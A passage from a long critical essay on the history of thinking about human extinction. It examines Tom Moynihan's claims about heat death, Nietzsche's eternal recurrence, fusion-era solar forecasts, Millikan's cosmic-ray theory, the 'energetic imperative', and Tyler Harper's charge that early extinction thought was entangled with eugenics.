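Moynihan's argument about eternal sufferers fails against Mainländer, because Mainländer's God has used himself up and nothing remains that could start again. Moynihan doesn't mention Mainländer in either the essay on Sade or the article on Hartmann. But a remark in the Sade essay fits both Mainländer and Hartmann: "A soteriology of infinite disvalue is a soteriology all over again", where a soteriology is a doctrine of salvation. Both give history a goal and treat the end as a release, and the universe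 doesn't carry on without us in either system. By Moynihan's definitions, they describe something closer to an apocalypse without a heaven than to human extinction.

### Nietzsche's cold star and the eternal recurrence

In 1873 Friedrich Nietzsche wrote a fable, which Hear This Idea quotes in its article on Moynihan's book. In a remote corner of the universe, clever animals on a star invented knowledge. "After nature had drawn a few breaths, the star grew cold", and the animals had to die. Nietzsche knew the physics behind this, and D'Iorio notes that in lectures in 1872 he had quoted what Helmholtz said about the loss of usable energy in his Königsberg talk. The fable is about a dying star, not heat death, and nature continues afterwards. The fable fits Moynihan's definition of extinction better than anything in Hartmann or Mainländer.

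Eight years later, in August 1881, Nietzsche arrived at the doctrine of eternal recurrence at Sils-Maria in the Swiss Alps. It holds that everything that happens has already happened infinitely often and will happen again in exactly the same way, so the clever animals would return. D'Iorio shows that Nietzsche had been reading Caspari's attack on Hartmann, and that he then sent for Caspari's 1874 pamphlet against Kelvin's forecast of heat death. Nietzsche accepted the endless repetition that Caspari and Dühring had treated as an absurdity refuting Hartmann.

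Nietzsche gave his clearest argument for eternal recurrence in an unpublished note of 1888, which Sinhababu sets out in *Nietzsche on the Eternal Recurrence*. He reasoned that the world contains a fixed quantity of force and a fixed number of centres of force, so it can take only a limited number of arrangements. Since time is infinite, some arrangement must return. Each arrangement determines the next, so the whole series then repeats, including every human life.

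Nietzsche also used the infinite past to argue against heat death. If the universe could reach a final state, it would have reached it already and would still be in it. Since things are still happening, there is no such state. He wrote that if mechanics leads to Kelvin's conclusion, it "stands refuted". Christians had used the same conflict between the second law, an infinite past and a still-active universe to argue for the creation. They kept the law and rejected the infinite past, while Nietzsche did the reverse without independent evidence that the past was infinite.

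His first premise is also weak. A fixed amount of force does not limit the number of arrangements, because two particles can be at any of infinitely many distances from each other. The sociologist Georg Simmel gave a counterexample in 1907. Three wheels turn on one axle, each with a mark on its rim, and the marks begin in line. The second wheel turns twice as fast as the first, and the third turns at 1/π times the speed of the first. The first two marks line up only when the first wheel has made a whole number of turns, *m*. The third wheel has then made *m*/π turns, which is never a whole number because π is irrational. The three wheels therefore never return to their starting position, even in infinite time.

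The French mathematician Henri Poincaré proved a weaker result that avoids this problem. In a closed mechanical system with a limited range of possible states, almost every state eventually recurs as closely as one likes, though perhaps never exactly. Poincaré won a prize for the work on 21 January 1889, eighteen days after Nietzsche's mental collapse. Sinhababu says Nietzsche's argument anticipated the theorem, but adds that neither applies to a universe that expands for ever, because its range of possible states has no limit.

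Heat death itself raises a further difficulty. Caspari had pointed out that if every possible arrangement occurs, the one in which all forces balance must occur too. In 1881 Nietzsche answered that such a balance was conceivable but had never occurred. Yet in his 1888 note he says that every possible combination is realised. Boltzmann's statistics offer a solution, because they allow a system to leave equilibrium, given enough time. Nietzsche could then have kept his recurrence, but with heat death as part of the cycle.

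Moynihan quotes the 1888 note as a late version of plenitude, and another in which Nietzsche connects recurrence with "strength (and barbarism!!)". Moynihan is right about the logic, since a species that always returns cannot be extinct for good. But recurrence was not an argument for omnicide. In his published works, Nietzsche used it mainly to ask whether a person could love life enough to want it again, which is a challenge to pessimism. He never published the physical argument, and many scholars doubt that he meant recurrence as a claim about the universe. Sinhababu thinks Nietzsche took it seriously as a hypothesis he could not prove.

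### Wells and Flammarion

H. G. Wells wrote about human extinction both with and without a dying sun. In "The Extinction of Man" (1894), whose opening line Hear This Idea also quotes, he blames "the excessive egotism of the human animal" for our failure to take the possibility seriously. He suggests that crabs, octopuses, ants or a new disease might replace or destroy us. He argues from the fossil record, in which dominant animals have repeatedly given way to obscure ones, rather than from astronomy. These dangers could arrive at any time, whereas the sun had millions of years left.

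In *The Time Machine* (1895), Wells's traveller goes more than thirty million years into the future and finds a huge red sun hanging still in the sky. The sun is burning out, and it appears still because the tides have slowed the Earth's rotation until one side always faces it. Charles Darwin's son George had studied this tidal braking. The traveller also uses George Darwin's work to explain why the weather is so warm in the year 802,701. He says that planets must eventually fall into the sun, and that each one makes it blaze up again. Kelvin had once similarly attributed the sun's heat to falling meteors. Wells's sun lasts far longer than Kelvin had predicted in 1887.

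In the novel, humanity has already split into two degenerate species, the Eloi and the Morlocks, by the year 802,701, so the dying sun does not kill it. When the traveller reaches the time of the red sun, he sees no sign of either species. In Moynihan's timeline, fears of degeneration eclipsed fears of extinction after Darwin. Wells put both fears into one story, which supports Harper's view that they belonged together.

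Camille Flammarion's *La Fin du monde* (1894), translated as *Omega*, relies on yet another physical explanation. Humanity survives a comet in the twenty-fifth century. Some ten million years later the last couple, Omegar and Eva, die on a frozen Earth while the sun is still shining. The planet has lost its water, and without water vapour the air can no longer hold the sun's warmth. The sun does go out later, but dead stars collide and new worlds form. In his essay, Moynihan quotes the novel's line "Nothing can be destroyed" as an example of the old consolation. Flammarion's belief in plenitude allows him to end the novel cheerfully even though everyone on Earth has died.

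### Adams and Spengler after 1900

In his entry for 1865, Moynihan mentions the "gloomy visions" of Henry Adams and Oswald Spengler, who both wrote after the nineteenth century. Their work is evidence of how long heat death stayed in people's minds, but not much evidence of how Victorians first received the idea.

Adams based *A Letter to American Teachers of History* (1910) on Kelvin's paper of 1852. He argued that if all energy tends to run down, the energy of human societies must too, so historians who teach progress contradict the physicists. This is a poor use of the second law, because the Earth is not an isolated system. It receives sunlight, and living things and societies can become more complex for as long as that continues. In any case, a decline that takes millions of years cannot explain what happens to a civilisation in a few centuries.

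Adams had tried to be more exact the year before, in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History". He borrowed the idea of phases from the American physicist Willard Gibbs and supposed that the length of each phase of thought, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would give way to an electrical one of about 17 years and then to a final one of about four, so that thought would reach its limit in 1921. The result depends on the unit of time. If Adams had counted in months, the mechanical phase would have lasted 3,600 months and the electrical phase 60, which is five years instead of 17.

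In *The Decline of the West*, whose first volume came out in 1918, Spengler argued that cultures grow old and die like organisms. He did not derive the decline from physics, but treated the theory of entropy as a symptom of the West's old age. He called the theory the irreligious form of the Norse myth of the twilight of the gods, in which the world's end completes a necessary development. An end that completes something is again closer to apocalypse than to extinction, and Spengler expected Western culture to die, not the human species.

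## How the long-term future grew again after 1900

Other writers of the period looked for practical ways to survive the Earth's limited future. In his timeline, Moynihan credits two Russians, the librarian Nikolai Fedorov and the schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, with realising in the 1890s that humanity could survive in the long run only by leaving the planet. He describes theirs as the first calls to escape extinction by settling elsewhere in the cosmos. But he also notes that Prince Vladimir Odoevsky imagined an economy beyond the Earth in 1844, as a way to avoid collapse from overpopulation. Odoevsky wrote before anyone had stated the second law of thermodynamics, so the idea of leaving the Earth did not depend on the expectation that the sun would die.

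Fedorov is an awkward predecessor for modern thinking about extinction. His "common task" was to bring every dead human back to life by scientific means, and he wanted other planets partly to house them. His promise was much the same as that of the principle of plenitude, but people would have to fulfil it themselves.

Tsiolkovsky, who later worked out much of the theory of rockets, suggested in 1895 that people could build a shell around the sun to catch all its light. The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of that light, a fraction given by *R*²/4*d*², where *R* is the Earth's radius (6.37 × 10⁶ m) and *d* is its distance from the sun (1.50 × 10¹¹ m). The scientist J. D. Bernal used nearly the same fraction when he proposed a similar sphere in the late 1920s, as Moynihan recounts in an essay for the magazine *TANK*. Such a shell would give humanity far more energy, but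 only while the sun lasted. To outlive the sun, people would have to reach other stars, and by Kelvin's 1887 estimate they had five or six million years to do it.

### Radioactivity and fusion

Radioactivity ruined only one of Kelvin's arguments about the age of the Earth. He had measured how quickly the temperature rises with depth in the Earth's crust, assumed that the heat was left over from a molten beginning, and calculated how long the planet had been cooling. But radium and uranium give off heat as they decay. In 1906 the physicist R. J. Strutt examined rocks from around the world and found many times more radium than he needed to explain all the heat the Earth loses. The geologist John Joly recalled in Scientific American's *Uranium and Geology* that Strutt therefore suggested the radium lay in an outer layer about 45 miles thick, with none below it.

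In 1915, Scientific American's *The Age of the Earth* explained that the discovery of radioactive elements had "invalidated completely" the argument from the Earth's crust but had barely affected the argument from the energy the sun radiates.

Radioactivity did, however, give geologists a way to date rocks, and some proved far too old for Kelvin's sun, which was powered by contraction. Uranium turns into lead at a constant rate. If all the lead in a crystal came from uranium, its age is ln(1 + *L*/*U*)/λ, where *L* and *U* are the numbers of lead and uranium atoms and λ is the fraction of uranium that decays each year, about 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰. A crystal with 17 atoms of lead for every 100 of uranium is about a billion years old. In *Available Energy*, Millikan (1928) cited such measurements of ore from the Black Hills as evidence that the world was at least a billion years old.

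Fusion solved the problem of the sun's energy supply. Four hydrogen atoms have about 0.7 per cent more mass than the helium atom they can form, and the difference becomes energy according to Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*². If the sun fuses a tenth of its mass before it leaves its present stable phase, it releases 0.007 × 0.1 × (1.99 × 10³⁰) × (3 × 10⁸)², or about 1.25 × 10⁴⁴ joules. This is some 330 times the energy it gained by contracting, and enough to sustain its present output for about ten billion years, nearly half of which have passed. The astronomer Arthur Eddington proposed this source in 1920, and by 1939 the physicist Hans Bethe had worked out the reactions.

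In between, some forecasts were much too high. The British astronomer James Jeans thought that stars turn matter entirely into radiation, which would yield over a thousand times more energy than the fusion calculation above. Moynihan reports that in 1929 Jeans expected the Earth to remain habitable for about "a million million years". The historian Arnold Toynbee calculated in 1935 that this left time for another 1,743 million civilisations.

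| Forecast | Subject | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1770s | Habitable Earth | 93,291 years |
| Helmholtz, 1871 | The sun | 17 million years |
| Kelvin, 1887 | The sun | 5 or 6 million years |
| Jeans, 1929 | Habitable Earth | 1 million million years |
| Today | Habitable Earth | roughly 1 billion years |
| Today | The sun's stable phase | about 5 billion years |
| Today | Last ordinary stars | roughly 10¹⁴ years |
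| Today | Evaporation of the largest black holes, close to heat death | roughly 10¹⁰⁰ years |

The last two figures assume that the universe keeps expanding. The Earth's figure is lower than the sun's because the sun grows about ten per cent brighter every billion years, and the oceans will probably evaporate long before it goes out. Buffon, Darwin and Flammarion had all expected life to end in the cold.

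### Millikan's self-renewing universe

Robert Millikan believed cosmic rays showed that the universe would never reach heat death. These rays reach the Earth from space and can pass through many metres of water. He and his colleague G. Harvey Cameron found three bands of them, which water absorbed at rates of 0.35, 0.08 and 0.04 per metre. Millikan then calculated the rates for rays produced by hydrogen combining in a single step into helium, oxygen or silicon. He got 0.30, 0.08 and 0.04, and concluded that the rays were the "birth-cries" of new atoms.

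The rays were as strong at midnight as at noon, so they did not come from the sun. Millikan inferred that atoms form in the space between the stars, and that stars are too hot inside for atoms to form there. This kind of process does power the sun, but it happens in the sun's interior, where Millikan had ruled it out.

If new atoms were still forming, the universe might be winding up as well as running down. *Physical World Growing Better* (Manawatu Times, 1929) reported Millikan's conviction that the physical universe is constantly being renewed. According to the newspaper report *Cosmic Rays*, by December 1930 he was comparing the universe to a clock that a creator keeps winding, and offering this as an argument against Jeans and Eddington. His hope for humanity on other Earths dates from this period, and his new atoms had the same role as Rankine's ether. The theory failed in the early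 1930s, when Arthur Compton showed that the strength of cosmic rays varies with latitude. The Earth's magnetic field was deflecting them, so most had to be charged particles and not the radiation Millikan had described.

Moynihan remarks that people found the idea of a fresh start elsewhere comforting once humans had begun "messing with atoms". Millikan saw no danger in this. In his 1928 address he made fun of the fear that a scientist might one day blow up the globe, arguing that common elements release no energy when they break apart. He called this one of nature's "fool-proof features". Uranium and thorium do release energy this way, but he thought them too rare to matter, ten years before chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom.

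### A universe with a beginning

In 1931 the Belgian physicist Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe had begun in something like an explosion. Astronomers already knew that the galaxies were moving apart, but expansion alone does not prove a beginning. From 1948 the British astronomer Fred Hoyle argued that new matter appears as the galaxies separate, so the universe always looks much the same. Most astronomers gave up Hoyle's theory after 1965, when radio astronomers detected radiation left over from a hot early universe.

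The dispute was still open when the American anthropologist Loren Eiseley considered what a beginning would mean for humanity. In *Is Man Alone in Space?*, Eiseley (1953) wrote that fifty years earlier many people had believed in infinite time, "in which man might arise again and again". He now had a "growing suspicion" that time was limited, in which case humans might never evolve again. If the chance of their evolving again somewhere were one in 10³⁰ in any given year, they would be certain to do so over endless time, but the chance over ten billion years would be only one in 10²⁰.

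Moynihan thinks that only the idea of a universe with a beginning and an end made extinction fully final. After Darwin and thermodynamics, people could still place their hopes in other suns and unlimited time, but if the universe itself ends, they have nothing beyond it to turn to.

In the *TANK* essay, Moynihan writes that Clausius's announcement of entropy in 1865 already made it impossible to believe that new suns and Earths would make up for the loss of ours. But *The bookends of time* says that belief survived, "undefeated", into the twentieth century. The later date better fits the evidence from Boltzmann, Flammarion and Millikan.

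A beginning limits the universe's past, but an endless future could still bring humans back, so the argument also depends on something like heat death to prevent that. It depends on space being finite as well. If space is infinite and contains matter like ours throughout, every possible arrangement of matter probably exists somewhere, including other Earths with people on them. Moynihan mentions that people now look to parallel universes for this sort of comfort, but his statement that there will be "no other Earths" goes further than cosmologists can. His claim is easier to defend if he means that no one will return anywhere we could ever reach or affect.

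Moynihan also relies too heavily on Eiseley's best-known line. *The bookends of time* quotes "the same hands will never twice build the golden cities of this world" to support its argument about cosmic time, but in Eiseley's article the line is about evolution on Earth. Eiseley says that complex social life has evolved at least thirty separate times among insects, and that an advanced brain might appear again too, but never in the same creature. If evolution is as unrepeatable as he thinks, this would be true even on an Earth that lasted for ever. On his view, the extinction of *Homo sapiens* also might not be the end of intelligence.

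### The energetic imperative

Moynihan ends *The bookends of time* by arguing that a mortal universe makes our actions matter more, and so is no reason for despair. The universe contains a finite amount of usable energy, and every act uses some that could have powered something else, so only a finite number of acts will ever take place. People can often undo what they have done, but that takes energy too, so every choice has some permanent effect. Moynihan concludes that we should direct energy towards what is beautiful and joyous rather than waste it, and he calls this the "energetic imperative".

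A finite supply of energy implies a finite number of acts only if every act uses at least some minimum amount. Otherwise one could use half the supply on the first act, a quarter on the second and so on without ever running out. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that life in an ever colder universe might do this by thinking more and more slowly. Astronomers have since found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which probably prevents it from cooling below a very low fixed temperature. Each thought would then always need some minimum amount of energy, so Moynihan's conclusion probably holds.

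It is harder to see why permanence should make an act important. Heating the water for a cup of tea takes about 84,000 joules, which then spread into the room and are no use to anyone. In Moynihan's sense, making the tea has as permanent an effect as ending a war. He accepts this, saying that the legacy is indelible "regardless of how trifling" the act. But if every act is permanent in this sense, including cruel ones, we cannot use permanence to decide which acts are worth doing. A cure for a disease is important because of the people it helps, and it would help them just as much if energy were unlimited.

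A limited supply does at least mean that using energy for one thing leaves less for others, so waste matters to anyone who already thinks some uses are better than others. Saving energy at home would make almost no difference on this scale, because nearly all the sun's output goes into empty space. The largest savings would come from building Tsiolkovsky's shell. Moynihan moves toward this idea in the *TANK* essay, where he quotes the novelist Olaf Stapledon's vision of a galaxy in which every solar system has "a gauze of light traps" around it.

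Pessimists drew other lessons from the same physics. Henry Adams thought that the final equilibrium left humanity only "a diversified agony" to look forward to. The French philosopher Georges Bataille admired the stars for squandering their energy and recommended that people imitate them. Moynihan replies that nature owes us nothing and commands nothing, so we have no reason to copy the stars' waste. The reply is sound, but it also means that the second law of thermodynamics can't give us a duty to conserve energy. A follower of Schopenhauer could accept every physical premise of the energetic imperative and be glad that energy is finite, because that limits how much suffering there can be.

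Moynihan argues, against Adams, that an unlimited supply of energy and value would make our actions trivial. He is right that one more good deed would not increase the total if the universe already contained an infinite amount of good. But someone in pain still has every reason to want it to stop, however often the same pain has occurred elsewhere. Nietzsche even thought that endless repetition gave a life more weight.

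### The case for protecting the future

Moynihan's case for preventing extinction depends on these totals. In the *TANK* essay, he argues that people create value, so it can be lost, and that as far as we know no other beings can judge what is good and try to bring it about. He cites an early statement of the stakes by the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote in 1874 that, from a utilitarian point of view, allowing human extinction would be the greatest conceivable crime.

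His fullest example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end humanity's future. Most people would think the opposite. He wrote that the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years, so if all of civilised history, including its possible future, were a day, what has happened so far would be a fraction of a second.

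People could make this argument before the new estimates of the sun's life, because the older estimates left a long enough future. Sidgwick wrote his sentence when physicists expected the sun to last only millions of years. On Kelvin's figure of six million years, the past 6,000 years of civilisation would take up about a minute and a half of Parfit's day, with nearly all of the day still ahead.

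A more serious disagreement is over whether we owe anything to people who may never exist. Bertrand Russell argued in 1958 that even a worldwide victory for totalitarianism would be better than nuclear annihilation, because people can recover from tyranny. The American philosopher Sidney Hook replied that Russell seemed to imagine millions of souls waiting to be born, and added that they might "become embodied elsewhere". Moynihan treats this last remark as a relic of the old belief that nothing is ever lost. But Hook also had a better objection that does not depend on the remark. If nobody is waiting to be born, it is unclear who is wronged when future generations never exist. Parfit's argument works only for those who think that a good future is worth creating for its own sake, or who value what humanity might still achieve.

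Moynihan has since changed part of his position. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, he says that his book gave humanity "too much unique significance", and he includes animals and other sentient beings among those for whom the world could be made better. He also says that studying the history of ideas turned him away from pessimism by persuading him that people have made real moral progress.

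### Harper's criticism

Tyler Harper is much less confident about that progress. In his review of *X-Risk* in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, he argues that ideas about preventing extinction have a "dark history" in eugenics, the movement to control human breeding, and that the book hides it. Harper objects to Moynihan's description of the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's programme as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution". Haldane wanted to grow embryos outside the womb to improve the human stock, but Moynihan compares the idea to later radical feminism without mentioning this purpose. Harper also quotes Moynihan's statement that the way to the future is "the path of bioenhancement", and takes it as an attempt to rehabilitate eugenics.

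Most of Harper's evidence comes from Britain between 1909 and 1936. The physician Caleb Saleeby declared that "eugenics is going to save the world". In Haldane's *Daedalus* (1923), an imaginary student of the future says that growing embryos artificially has saved civilisation from the fertility of "less desirable" people. In 1928 the doctor Charles Bond compared the supposedly unfit poor to cancer cells and said we should welcome "the extinction of the degenerate race". The biologist Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that without eugenics "humanity will gradually destroy itself".

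These quotations show that some of the people who worried about humanity's long-term survival were eugenicists, and that they thought the two causes belonged together. A history that presents Haldane and Stapledon favourably should have included this. The quotations are weaker evidence that eugenics produced the concern with extinction. Several are about the collapse of civilisation or the survival of a race rather than human extinction. Stapledon did warn in a 1931 broadcast that the Earth might be rid of "the microbe, man", but the causes he named were accidents and natural catastrophes. Sidgwick's and Parfit's arguments do not depend on breeding.

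Harper calls the aim of preventing extinction laudable, describes Moynihan as thoughtful and modest, and considers Torres's claim that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's ideas could lead to genocide "rather hyperbolic". He also points out that Haldane opposed imperialism and that Huxley spoke out against the Nazi programme. But he worries that well-meaning people once used the good of the species to decide whose lives were worth continuing, and that wealthy donors now have great influence over research on extinction. The same worry applies to the energetic imperative, since somebody has to decide which uses of energy count as beautiful and which as waste.

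Moynihan does not appear to have published a reply. His admission to 80,000 Hours is about humanity's importance compared with other beings, not eugenics. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers the broader charge against people who give priority to the far future. It calls equating transhumanism with eugenics "farcical", but accepts that some proposals for making humanity safer could worsen inequality. Even if the post is right, it does not answer Harper's complaint about the book, because Haldane and Huxley openly supported eugenics under that name.
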